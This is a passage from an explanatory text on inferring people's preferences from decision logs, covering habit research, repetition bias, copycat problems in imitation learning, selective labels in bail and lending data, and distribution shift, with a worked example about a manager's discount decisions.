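The analyst can't tell from the log which row applies, because a strong preference can produce the same pattern as a habit. If the receptionist prefers A and mostly presses "order again", the chance of another order from A is 0.98 every week. The chance is the same if she chooses afresh each week and picks A, her favourite, 98 per cent of the time. An unbroken run favours inertia only if the analyst assumes a weaker preference. Someone who chose afresh each week and picked her favourite 80 per cent of the time would produce twenty orders from A only about 1 per cent of the time, even if she preferred A. Someone who preferred B but repeated herself at the 0.9 rate would do so about 4 per cent of the time.

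Switches are much more informative than repeats. If the receptionist orders from B in week 21, she must have made a new choice, so that one order counts 4 to 1 in favour of B and cuts the odds for A from 13 to 1 to 3.3 to 1. An analyst who treated all the orders as independent would barely change their conclusion, because the odds for A would still be hundreds of billions to one.

### Testing for habit

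People might repeat a choice out of habit. Psychologists test for habit by making the result of a behaviour unattractive and checking whether the behaviour continues. Adams and Dickinson developed this outcome-devaluation test with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. They then let it eat pellets until it is full, or make it feel sick after eating them, and put it back at the lever. The lever no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn anything new about pressing it. A rat with moderate training now presses less, but a rat with extensive training keeps pressing, which researchers call a habit.

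In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave filmgoers at a cinema popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale, but people who usually ate it there ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh.

*On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* offers another explanation. Regular popcorn eaters may feel that a film is incomplete without popcorn, in which case eating it stale still achieves something they want. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* makes a similar objection to tests that devalue popcorn by letting people eat their fill of it. People may also enjoy the smell, the sound of chewing, or just having something to do, and a full stomach needn't spoil any of these.

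In a second experiment by Neal, Wood and colleagues, regular eaters who had to use their non-dominant hand ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Changing hands shouldn't affect a wish for the full cinema experience, so that wish probably doesn't explain the whole result. Regular eaters also ate less of the stale popcorn when they watched videos in a meeting room, as we would expect if the cinema itself had triggered the eating.

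An analyst can search a decision record for decisions that stayed the same when circumstances changed. If a receptionist ordered the usual twelve lunches in a week when nine of her colleagues were on holiday, she probably ordered out of habit. But the lunch log doesn't show who was on holiday, and even with that information, the analyst would have to rule out other goals, such as meeting the caterer's minimum order.

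### Habits are hard to produce in the laboratory

The rat experiments suggest that enough repetition turns a choice into a habit, but the evidence in people is weaker. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the research, only one experiment had shown that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In it, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people press keys to earn snacks. After eating their fill of one snack, people who had trained for three days kept pressing for it more than people who had trained for one day.

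De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra training, and failed each time. Two of the experiments were independent attempts to replicate the snack study. In another, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised with each on-screen signal twice, and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it would get no more shocks. A student with a strong habit would have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but longer practice didn't make this more common.

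These failures don't contradict the popcorn result, because the popcorn eaters had formed their habits over years of cinema visits, whereas the students had practised for part of an afternoon. De Wit and colleagues also suggest that the tests may be insensitive to the amount of training. Still, the failures are a reason not to assume that a choice is a habit because someone has made it twenty times.

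Some later experiments have succeeded in inducing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a game on participants' phones produced habits. But the most engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to stop when the reward lost its value, so the number of repetitions poorly predicted who had formed a habit. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after about an hour of training. However, the researchers excluded about half the participants in one version and 30 per cent in another, and they have not yet compared the task with real-life habits.

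Other researchers think the tests find habits where there are none. According to *The evaluation of devaluation*, someone who is full may keep working for snacks to save them for later. The paper therefore uses money, and makes the devalued result an actual loss. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* points out that when people lose nothing by responding, it is sensible to keep responding as long as there is any chance of a reward. This objection applies to many decision records, since pressing "order again" or accepting a default takes almost no effort. Many such clicks in a row could come from habit, a mild preference, or a reasonable judgment that the choice isn't worth thinking about.

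### Repetition and later choices

People may also favour an option because they have chosen it before, a tendency psychologists call repetition bias. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* notes that this bias doesn't depend directly on past rewards and distinguishes it from the habits in devaluation studies.

The largest test so far is *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025), which reports nine decision tasks with 351 people and a reanalysis of six earlier datasets with another 350. In a typical task, participants chose between abstract pictures that sometimes paid ten cents. Pictures A and C each paid 70 per cent of the time, but A always appeared with B, which paid 50 per cent of the time, while C appeared with D, which paid 20 per cent of the time. Because C was so clearly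 better than D, people chose C more often than they chose A.

The experimenters then offered A and C together for the first time. The two pictures gave equally good rewards, but in tasks of this kind with full feedback, 73 per cent of people chose C. They may have remembered how much better C was than D, or they may have favoured C because they had chosen it more often. To separate the two explanations, Wagner and colleagues ran a task in which the A–B pair appeared 50 times and the C–D pair only 30 times, so that people chose A more often than C. In that task, 71 per cent preferred A.

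This is good evidence that the preference for C didn't come only from comparing it with a bad partner. It is weaker evidence that the act of choosing created the preference, because participants who saw A more often also learned more about it and may have preferred the picture they were surer of. Wagner and colleagues found that in tasks like these, people's estimates of how often a picture paid tended to agree more closely for pictures chosen more often.

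When two pictures had equal value, people also tended to give a higher payoff estimate to the one they had chosen more often. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in choice frequency account for about 18 per cent of the variation in the estimates. Repetition may have raised the estimates, but someone who happened to overestimate one picture early on would also have chosen it more often and given it a higher estimate at the end. The estimates also measured what people believed about the payoffs, not how much they liked the pictures.

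Wagner and colleagues propose a simple model of the bias. Each option has a learned value Q and a repetition bias R. After every choice, the chosen option's bias moves towards 1,

R ← R + η(1 − R)

and the biases of the options that the person passed over shrink towards 0 at the same rate η. The person then chooses by the same exponential formula as in the candy example, but with β(Q + R) in place of the utility U, where β sets how consistently they pick the higher total. This model fitted best in 12 of the 15 datasets and came second in the other three.

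If the model is right, an analyst who fits the usual formula will mistake Q + R for the person's utility. Suppose η is 0.1, rewards run from 0 to 1, and R starts at 0. If the person chooses the same option ten times in a row, R rises to 0.65, which is enough to make a poor option look better than a good one.

Something like this seems to have happened in one of the older datasets. Participants sometimes preferred a picture that lost them money to one that earned them money. Whenever this happened, people had chosen the losing picture more often during training. They could have had a good reason to, because some pictures appeared only with others that lost money more often. A record of those choices would show a person repeatedly choosing a loss, and would mislead anyone who didn't know the alternatives.

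The experiments used small stakes and fixed payoffs. Wagner and colleagues suggest that repetition may matter less when circumstances are volatile. It's unclear how large the effect would be for, say, a manager who approves discounts.

### Taste or inertia

Economists faced the same problem in employment records. Someone who was unemployed last year is more likely to be unemployed this year, and James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) distinguished two possible reasons. People may differ in lasting ways, so that some always find it harder to get work. Or a spell of unemployment may itself make the next one more likely, perhaps because employers distrust a gap in someone's CV. Heckman called this second effect state dependence, and when the event is a choice, it amounts to inertia.

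The log fits both a stable taste for A and inertia, but the two explanations differ in what would have happened if the office had started with B. The receptionist would probably have ended up with A anyway if she has a stable taste for it, but she might have ordered from B twenty times if her orders come from inertia.

An analyst can mistake habit for preference, or preference for habit. If half of receptionists strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, those who ordered from A last week will mostly do so again, even if they all choose afresh every time. An analyst who ignores their different tastes will think that last week's order caused this week's. Heckman called this spurious state dependence. Longer logs don't necessarily help, but it does help to see what people order when the options change and their tastes presumably don't.

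Benjamin Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large American employer that replaced its health plans one year and required every employee to choose from the new menu. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, even though prices had changed substantially. New employees still had to make an active choice, so Handel could compare them with existing employees who faced the same prices.

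Existing employees were much more likely to be in plans that had been attractive at the old prices. The price changes had made some of their plans worse than another available plan no matter what medical care they needed, yet most of the employees in this position kept their plan. Handel estimated that inertia cost the average employee about $2,000 a year. An analyst who treated each renewal as a fresh choice would therefore greatly overestimate how much employees liked their plans.

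The $2,000 includes inattention, but also the trouble of switching and of learning about other plans, which some people may reasonably decide to avoid. The exact figure also depends on how Handel models employees' attitudes to risk. But $2,000 would be a lot to pay to avoid some paperwork, and it is hard to explain why anyone who had compared the plans would stay in one that was worse in every case. It seems likely that many of the employees who stayed in such a plan never compared it with the others.

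Most decision records don't include an event like the one Handel used. A company could create one by occasionally removing the default and asking customers to choose again. At least with the numbers in the lunch example, one such choice would be stronger evidence of a customer's intent than nineteen automatic renewals.

### Software that copies the last action

Imitation learning is vulnerable to the same problem, because a model that is given the expert's last action can predict the next one by repeating it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A program that always copied the driver's previous action would be wrong only when the light changed, so it would score almost perfectly on the recording. But if the program controlled the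 car, the car would never pull away.

Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expected it to arise when an expert's successive actions are similar and the model can infer the previous action from its input. A driving program, for example, doesn't need a record of the pedals, because two successive camera images show whether the car was moving.

They tested this on six simulated robots by training imitators that saw the current and previous states. In all six, the imitator's actions were easier to predict from its own earlier actions than the expert's were. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error for the imitator was one-eighth of the error for the expert. A two-legged robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating its last movement and never bent, and some cheetah-like robots never started moving.

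A model trained to imitate an expert may rely on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this causal confusion and gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, and so fail to brake for a pedestrian. A model trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road, and drives better.

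The discount log could cause both problems. Suppose it has a column showing whether the customer's last request succeeded. A model that copies this column may predict the manager's decisions well but keep approving discounts for a customer who has stopped paying. Another column might show whether the company has issued a credit, which happens only after the manager approves. A model that relied on this column would look excellent in testing but be useless for new requests, which have no credit yet.

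Ordinary tests on held-out records often miss these errors. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared two programs in a realistic driving game. The program given the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than the one without them. But when the programs drove, the one given past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision figures varied widely. Part of the reason is that small errors lead an imitator into situations that are missing from the expert's recorded driving.

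### Attempts to stop the copying

De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which facts actually influence the expert. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so a log with ten columns allows 1,024. They train one network that can act on any of these sets. They then look for the right set either by asking the expert about the cases where the sets lead to the most disagreement, or by letting the network act on different sets and seeing which does best.

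For the discount log, the company could show the manager two copies of a request that differ only in whether the customer's last request succeeded. If her decision stays the same, the model should probably ignore that column. This method requires that the manager still be available to answer, or that there be a safe way to test the software.

Wen and colleagues instead train the model to discard information about the previous action. During training, a second network learns to predict the previous action from the model's internal summary of its observations, and they penalize the model when the prediction succeeds. But the right action often resembles the last one, so removing all information about the last action would do harm. They therefore also give the second network the correct next action, so the model can keep whatever the two actions have in common.

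This more than doubled the two-legged robot's average score, from 592 to 1,296, although the expert scored 2,428. In the hopping task, a version that used only this technique was about ten times worse than the ordinary imitator at predicting the expert's recorded actions, but it scored more than twice as high when it controlled the robot. A company that chose the model that best predicted its records would have chosen the one that controlled the robot worse. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method had not yet significantly improved results when robots had to work from images.

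There have been many other proposals. Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, according to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025). Wen and colleagues tried a similar technique on their robots, but it did poorly. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the model towards what mattered to people by using records of where they looked while performing a task.

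Some newer models rely too little on their past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared older imitators with diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise. The older imitators repeated themselves more than the expert did, as Wen and colleagues had found, while the diffusion policies' actions depended too little on their previous ones. Torne and colleagues therefore trained the diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, and success rates tripled on average. A remedy for copying could thus make some newer systems worse.

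Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, argue that the underlying problem is a lack of varied histories to learn from. One of their simulated robots had to enter a password on a keypad, which required remembering how many buttons it had pressed. When they trained it explicitly to keep count, it got better at counting in the expert's recordings, but in its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent and its success rate from 56 to 19 per cent. The expert's recordings contained too few of the mistakes and corrections that the robot would make itself.

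The paper's solution is to have a separate vision-language model pick out a few important moments from the robot's history, such as each button press, and give the robot only those. On real robots, success rates were 70 per cent higher than with the best alternative tested. The discount company could try something similar by giving its model a short list of important events, such as outages and missed payments, instead of every past decision.

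More data also helps. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) compares nearly 200 trained policies and finds that longer histories cause relatively little trouble with a suitable design and enough examples. But the problem remains. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robots trained to pack fast food from demonstrations that always began with two burgers on the table. The demonstrator packed one burger first, so one burger left on the table meant it was time for the next step. When a test began with only one burger, the robots skipped it and went straight to the fries.

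Preference inference can suffer from causal confusion too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which models learned what people valued from their comparisons of pairs of robot movements. The models sometimes learned the wrong features even after many comparisons.

Repetition is also weak evidence when the software itself produced it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites 2021 work on "delusions" in sequence-prediction models, which draw false conclusions when they treat their own past actions as evidence about the world. Suppose an agent takes over the lunch orders and chooses A because the receptionist ordered from A twenty times. After a year, the log shows 72 orders from A. The agent would have placed its 52 orders whichever caterer she preferred, so they shouldn't change the odds that she prefers A. An agent that can't tell its own orders from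 hers will still grow more confident with each order it places.

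## What the decision-maker knew and the record left out

Even a log that contains only the manager's own decisions leaves out much of what she was responding to. It may omit facts she saw, such as the outage. It may also omit the options she had, so an approved 20 per cent discount looks like her ideal answer when the form allowed only 20 per cent or nothing. And it can't contain the outcomes of the options she didn't take. If she gave a customer a discount and the customer stayed, nobody will know whether the customer would have stayed anyway.

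*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem of missing outcomes its usual name. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when past decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this also makes new AI systems hard to test, because the test data come from the human decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

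### One log, two approval rates

Suppose the manager decided 100 discount requests last year. The log shows only the bottom row of this table.

| Requests | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an outage | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| No outage | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 42 | 42% |

The 42 per cent approval rate describes neither the requests that followed an outage nor the rest. After an outage, approving is worth 2.2 more to the manager than refusing, and otherwise it is worth 2.2 less, so she has a fairly firm policy. An analyst who lacks the outage column and applies the exponential formula from the candy example will find that approving is worth about 0.3 less to her than refusing, and will conclude that she is nearly indifferent and decides almost at random. A longer log wouldn't help, because 10,000 requests in the same proportions would only give a more precise estimate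 of 42 per cent.

Now suppose that outages cause 80 of the next 100 requests. An analyst with only the log would forecast 42 approvals. The same manager would approve about 74 (72 of the outage requests and 2 of the other 20), although her preferences have not changed.

Software that has to decide each request could do even worse. If it has only the overall rate, it can best match last year's decisions by refusing every request, which would match the manager's decisions 58 times out of 100. On the new requests, refusing everything would match her decisions only 26 times out of 100. Software whose data included an outage column would match them about 90 times out of 100 in both years.

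### Gaps in a court's records

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps like this in about 22,000 bail decisions from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. At each hearing, a magistrate hears the prosecution and the defence, then decides whether to release the defendant on a personal bond or require cash bail.

For each of 21 magistrates, the researchers generated every simple decision tree that predicted the magistrate's rulings about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 and has a case pending. The researchers called a ruling unexplainable if all of these trees predicted it incorrectly.

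Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 per cent of rulings were unexplainable. The researchers read the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of these rulings. Every one involved a clerical error, a charge in another county that the data didn't cover, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but was missing from the data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who searches a hearing record for an unusual detail will probably find one, even in cases that the trees predicted correctly. But it is a reason not to assume that a surprising decision was arbitrary.

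Missing facts can also lead an analyst to mistake a regular pattern for a preference. Some magistrates seemed to favour releasing people who were subject to a hold by the federal immigration agency, but the paperwork suggested that the magistrates expected the agency to deal with these defendants anyway.

Manchanda and colleagues set aside the rulings that no decision tree could explain. A small tree could then match at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. However, excluding those rulings raises the score. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a program that always refused would look fairly accurate too.

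The record may not show who made each decision. In one comparison of similar cases, the same magistrate gave the same ruling 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. A model trained on the whole court's rulings, with no column for the magistrate, may therefore describe a pattern of decisions that no single magistrate follows.

### Filling in missing outcomes

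When the record leaves out facts the decision-maker knew, it is harder to estimate the outcomes that were never observed. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants whose files look identical. She releases 70, and 7 of them commit another offence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judges, notes that it is tempting to assume jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. On that assumption, 3 of the 30 she jailed would have offended if released.

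But the judge may have jailed those 30 because of something she saw in court, such as a threat to a witness. Without an assumption about her reasons, anywhere from none to all of the 30 might have offended if released, so the rate for the whole 100 could be between 7 and 37 per cent.

Economists call it partial identification when the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches such ranges when it compares algorithms with human decision-makers who see more than the record holds. It gets a single answer only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision was unrelated to the outcome, and that people of every recorded type had some chance of each decision.

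The second assumption often fails. If a bank refuses every applicant who has no fixed address, its records contain no repaid or defaulted loans for such people, and reweighting can't create any. This helps explain why De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the record contains everything the expert saw. They propose using the experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. If loan officers nearly always refuse a certain type of applicant, the model could treat that refusal as evidence that the loan would have gone bad. This is reasonable if the officers agree because they know something, but harmful if they share a prejudice.

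*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers another remedy, which uses disagreement between decision-makers, since one might approve a person whom another turns down. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a more lenient judge gets 100 defendants just like the first judge's. She releases 90, and 12 of them offend. Because only 10 outcomes are missing, the rate for the whole group must lie between 12 and 22 per cent, a much narrower range than before.

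### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which shares some authors with *The Inversion Problem*, used differences in leniency between judges to compare them with an algorithm. It drew on about 758,000 bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained the algorithm on released defendants to predict, from facts in the file, who would get into trouble before trial. They then tested whether it could choose whom to jail better than the judges had.

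One way to make the comparison is a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. In the example above, the lenient judge released 90 defendants, so the court knows how all 90 behaved. The algorithm ranks them by risk and "jails" the top 20. That leaves 70 people free, the same number that the stricter judge released, and all of their outcomes are known. If only 5 of those 70 offended, against 7 of the stricter judge's, the algorithm did better.

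Contraction can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge, so it doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm released any of the 10 people she jailed. The algorithm also benefits from whatever she noticed about those 10, even though none of it was in the file.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that goes beyond contraction by also releasing people whom judges had jailed. According to *Man and machine*, the researchers again used the random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency to estimate how those people would have behaved. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

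A judge may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or may want to avoid jailing too many people of one race. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for these aims and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This doesn't rule out every other aim, such as sparing a single parent from jail. But the estimated gains are large, and unlogged facts and unmeasured aims seem unlikely to account for all of them. If they don't, software that imitated these judges would copy mistakes that the judges themselves would want to avoid.

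### Testing for mistakes

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test for whether a decision-maker's predictions are systematically wrong. The test has to allow for the possibility that a judge who seems to be making mistakes knew something the file left out.

Suppose a judge releases a defendant whenever the risk she sees is below some threshold. If she assesses risk accurately, the people she releases are below the threshold and the people she jails are above it, whatever private information she used. So the people she releases from one age group can't be more dangerous on average than the people she jails from another. If 30 per cent of the 20-year-olds she released went on to offend, but at most 20 per cent of the 50-year-olds she jailed would have done so, then she must have misjudged how risk varies with age, and no private information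 can justify her decisions.

This reasoning assumes that the judge uses the same threshold for both ages. A judge who accepts more risk to keep young people out of jail could produce the same numbers without making any error. The analyst also needs an upper limit on how many of the jailed 50-year-olds would have offended if released, which might come from the random assignment of cases to more lenient judges. Under assumptions like these, Rambachan finds that a substantial share of New York City's bail judges make systematic mistakes.

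An analyst doesn't have to assume a particular threshold. *Revealed Information* (2024) shows how to work out which combinations of values and prior beliefs would make a judge's decisions consistent with her having some information about reoffending. Many combinations may fit, but the method can still rule some out.

An outsider also can't always tell who knows more. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) considers two people with different information and an outsider who sees only the results of the options taken. No test can identify the better-informed person if the two decide one after the other. A test does exist if they decide at the same time, but it gives the decision-maker an incentive to choose badly, possibly no better than at random.

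The paper suggests asking both people to forecast the result of the option the decision-maker takes. The discount company could similarly have the manager enter, with each approval, how likely she thinks the customer is to stay. It could then check those forecasts against whether the customers stayed, although it still wouldn't learn what they would have done without a discount.

### Models that beat the people they copy

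Software trained on someone's decisions will not necessarily do worse than that person, even though the person saw more. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found that a model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert.

Goldberg studied the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test results to classify 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to predict that psychologist's judgments. The psychologists' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, while the models' predictions averaged 0.31. The difference was small but surprising, because the models were fitted only to the psychologists' judgments.

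The usual explanation is that the models removed inconsistency. A psychologist might weigh the same score differently on Monday and Friday, whereas the model always gives it the same weight. Judges are probably inconsistent in similar ways. According to *Man and machine*, they receive so many signals from lawyers, reports and defendants that some of what influences them is noise.

Robyn Dawes (1979) showed that the weights hardly mattered. On Goldberg's data, formulas with random weights did about as well as the models of the psychologists, with an average correlation of 0.30, as long as each score counted in the right direction. Weighting every score equally did better, at 0.34. So a model that outperforms an expert may not reflect how the expert thinks.

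Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that a model of past judgments inherits every limitation of human judgment except inconsistency, so it would still miss the knee problems that clinicians miss.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl had argued since the 1950s that formulas often predict better than clinicians, but he also described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to be reflected in a formula built from his past evenings.

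Whether to trust the person or the formula depends on how much the person's extra knowledge improves their estimates and how much noise their judgment adds. Suppose the manager estimates each customer's chance of leaving, and her moods typically throw her estimates off by 15 percentage points. A formula is right about ordinary customers, but it misses the 60-point increase when a rival has just bought the customer's company.

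If we square the errors, as statisticians often do, the manager's average is 225 (15²). The formula's squared error is 3,600 (60²) for customers whom a rival has bought and zero for everyone else. If rivals have bought one customer in 100, the formula's average is only 36, so it is much better overall despite being badly wrong about that customer. The two are equally good at one customer in 16, and the manager is better if the share is higher.

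By this standard, the outages in the discount log are too common to be broken legs, since they were the reason for 40 per cent of the requests. A formula that omits them lacks a basic input, so the company should add a column for outages instead of relying on someone to override the formula.

For rare facts, it would be best to use the formula by default and let people override it when they know something decisive. But people seem to override formulas far too readily. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The rest outperformed the algorithm, and there was some evidence that they made better use of relevant facts it didn't have. So a company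 should probably allow overrides for specific facts that someone can check, such as a sale to a rival, but not for a general feeling about a customer.

These findings are about predictions that eventually turn out right or wrong, and they apply less well to what a person wants. If a receptionist who usually orders lunch from caterer A asks for caterer B this Friday, a model of her past orders would dismiss the request as inconsistency. But she may want B this time, and then the departure from her record is the most useful evidence of her intent.

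### Rebuilding the situation

An analyst can sometimes recover missing facts from another record made at the time. The discount company's servers probably logged when the service went down, so the company could match those times to the dates of the requests. This is much safer than asking a model to guess which customers had an outage.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, tried to recover the options that online shoppers had in front of them. They used data from 46 Amazon shoppers, including saved copies of the web pages. For each click, they gave a language model the page's code and a summary of the action, and the model sorted the options on the page into main choices, secondary choices and irrelevant ones. In later steps, the model inferred beliefs that might explain why the shopper chose one option over another and combined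 them into a profile.

The saved pages are valuable evidence, but a page may include products the shopper never scrolled down to. Using a model to estimate which options the shopper seriously considered already requires guessing at the shopper's preferences, which are what the analyst wants to find out.

The next step involves more guesswork. When one shopper selected a "Cashmere Vanilla" product from eight variants, the model inferred that the shopper "values subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". That may be right, but the shopper may also have disliked the other scents or clicked just to see the price.

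Chen and colleagues tested the finished profiles in four ways, but none of the tests checked whether the reconstructed options were the ones shoppers had considered. With the profiles, a language model predicted the shopper's exact next action 25.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.1 per cent without any profile and 17.1 per cent with a profile based on interviews and surveys. The researchers caution that their profiles may have done better partly because their format suited the task.

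The profiles were much worse at capturing the shoppers' personalities. When the system used a single interpretation of each shopper, the average correlation between its personality estimates and the shoppers' own reports was −0.10 or −0.01, depending on the method. Combining seven interpretations, and relying on population averages where the evidence was weak, raised the correlation to 0.10. With so few shoppers, even that result is consistent with no relationship. The process cost about $79 per shopper, mostly because the model had to read so many web pages.

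Reconstructing someone's reasons is riskier than reconstructing their options, because no saved page shows the reasons. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Imitation*, built a simulator at Tencent, a Chinese internet company, that predicts how users will respond to an advert and writes out the thinking behind the response. Nobody had recorded what the real users were thinking, so a large language model supplied the training examples. The researchers kept the model's reasoning if it predicted the user's action correctly. Otherwise, they told it what the user had done and asked for new reasoning that led to that action.

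The researchers acknowledge that some of this reasoning may be hallucinated, and they use another language model to filter out poor examples. The filter can catch reasoning that contradicts the user's history. But if a user tapped an advert by accident, the filter cannot reject a plausible explanation of why it interested them.

The discount log shows how an invented reason can distort an inference. Suppose a model fills in the missing outage column by assuming that the manager approved a request if and only if there had been an outage. It would be right about 90 of the 100 requests, but it would invent six outages and miss four real ones. The completed log would show a manager who approves every request after an outage and refuses all the others, so a reader would have no reason to ask why she had given six customers a discount when there had been no outage.

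## Distribution shift: when new cases differ from the recorded ones

Suppose the discount company improves its log to record every fact the manager used in each decision, and trains software that reproduces her decisions almost perfectly. The software may still fail next year, because the new requests may differ from last year's. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it now handles.

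### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the recorded facts of a case and y the right decision. Then p(x) is how common each kind of case is, p(y | x) is how likely each decision is to be right for that kind of case, and p(y) is how often each decision is right overall. Here p describes the past cases and q the new ones.

Suppose a discount is right if the customer would otherwise leave, and the only useful clue is whether the customer mentions a rival's offer. Last year, 20 per cent of the customers who asked for a discount mentioned a rival's offer. Of these, 60 per cent would have left without a discount, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

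In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the right decision for a given case doesn't, so q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). For example, the rival hires more salespeople, and 35 per cent of customers now mention an offer. The offer is no better than before, so 60 per cent of the customers who get it still leave.

In label shift, the share of cases that call for each decision changes, but the cases that call for a given decision look the same as before. In symbols, q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x | y) = p(x | y). Suppose the company raises its prices, and half the customers who ask for a discount now want to leave. The share who mention a rival's offer is still 60 per cent among those who want to leave and 10 per cent among the rest.

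In concept shift, the right decision for a given case changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which defines all three kinds in these symbols, adds the condition that the cases stay the same, q(x) = p(x). For example, the rival might improve its offer, so that 90 per cent of the customers who mention it would leave. A change in the company's aims or in a person's tastes could also cause concept shift.

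| | Last year | Rival contacts more customers (covariate shift) | Company raises prices (label shift) | Rival improves its offer (concept shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who mention a rival | 20% | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| Of these, would leave | 60% | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| Of the others, would leave | 10% | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| All customers who would leave | 20% | 27.5% | 50% | 26% |

An analyst who sees the new requests but doesn't yet know who would leave has only the top row. If it rises from 20 to 35 per cent, the analyst can't tell whether the rival has more salespeople or customers are angry about prices. The cause matters because the company should be giving discounts to nearly twice as many people if customers are angry about prices. If the rival has improved its offer, the top row doesn't change.

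The analyst can fill in the rest of the column by assuming a particular kind of shift. Under label shift, the share s of customers who would leave must satisfy 0.6s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.35, so s = 0.5. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) does the same calculation with the predictions of any existing model in place of the mention of a rival, provided the predictions differ enough between outcomes. In this example, if leavers and stayers mentioned rivals equally often, the equation could not identify s.

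Lipton and colleagues suggest using the direction of causation to judge which kind of shift is plausible. Label shift is plausible when the outcome causes the facts, as a disease causes symptoms. In their example, a hospital trains a pneumonia model in August, when 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease, and in January the model flags 5 per cent. During an epidemic a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia, so a model trained in August will probably flag too few people. Covariate shift is more plausible when the facts cause the outcome, as when a good offer makes a customer leave.

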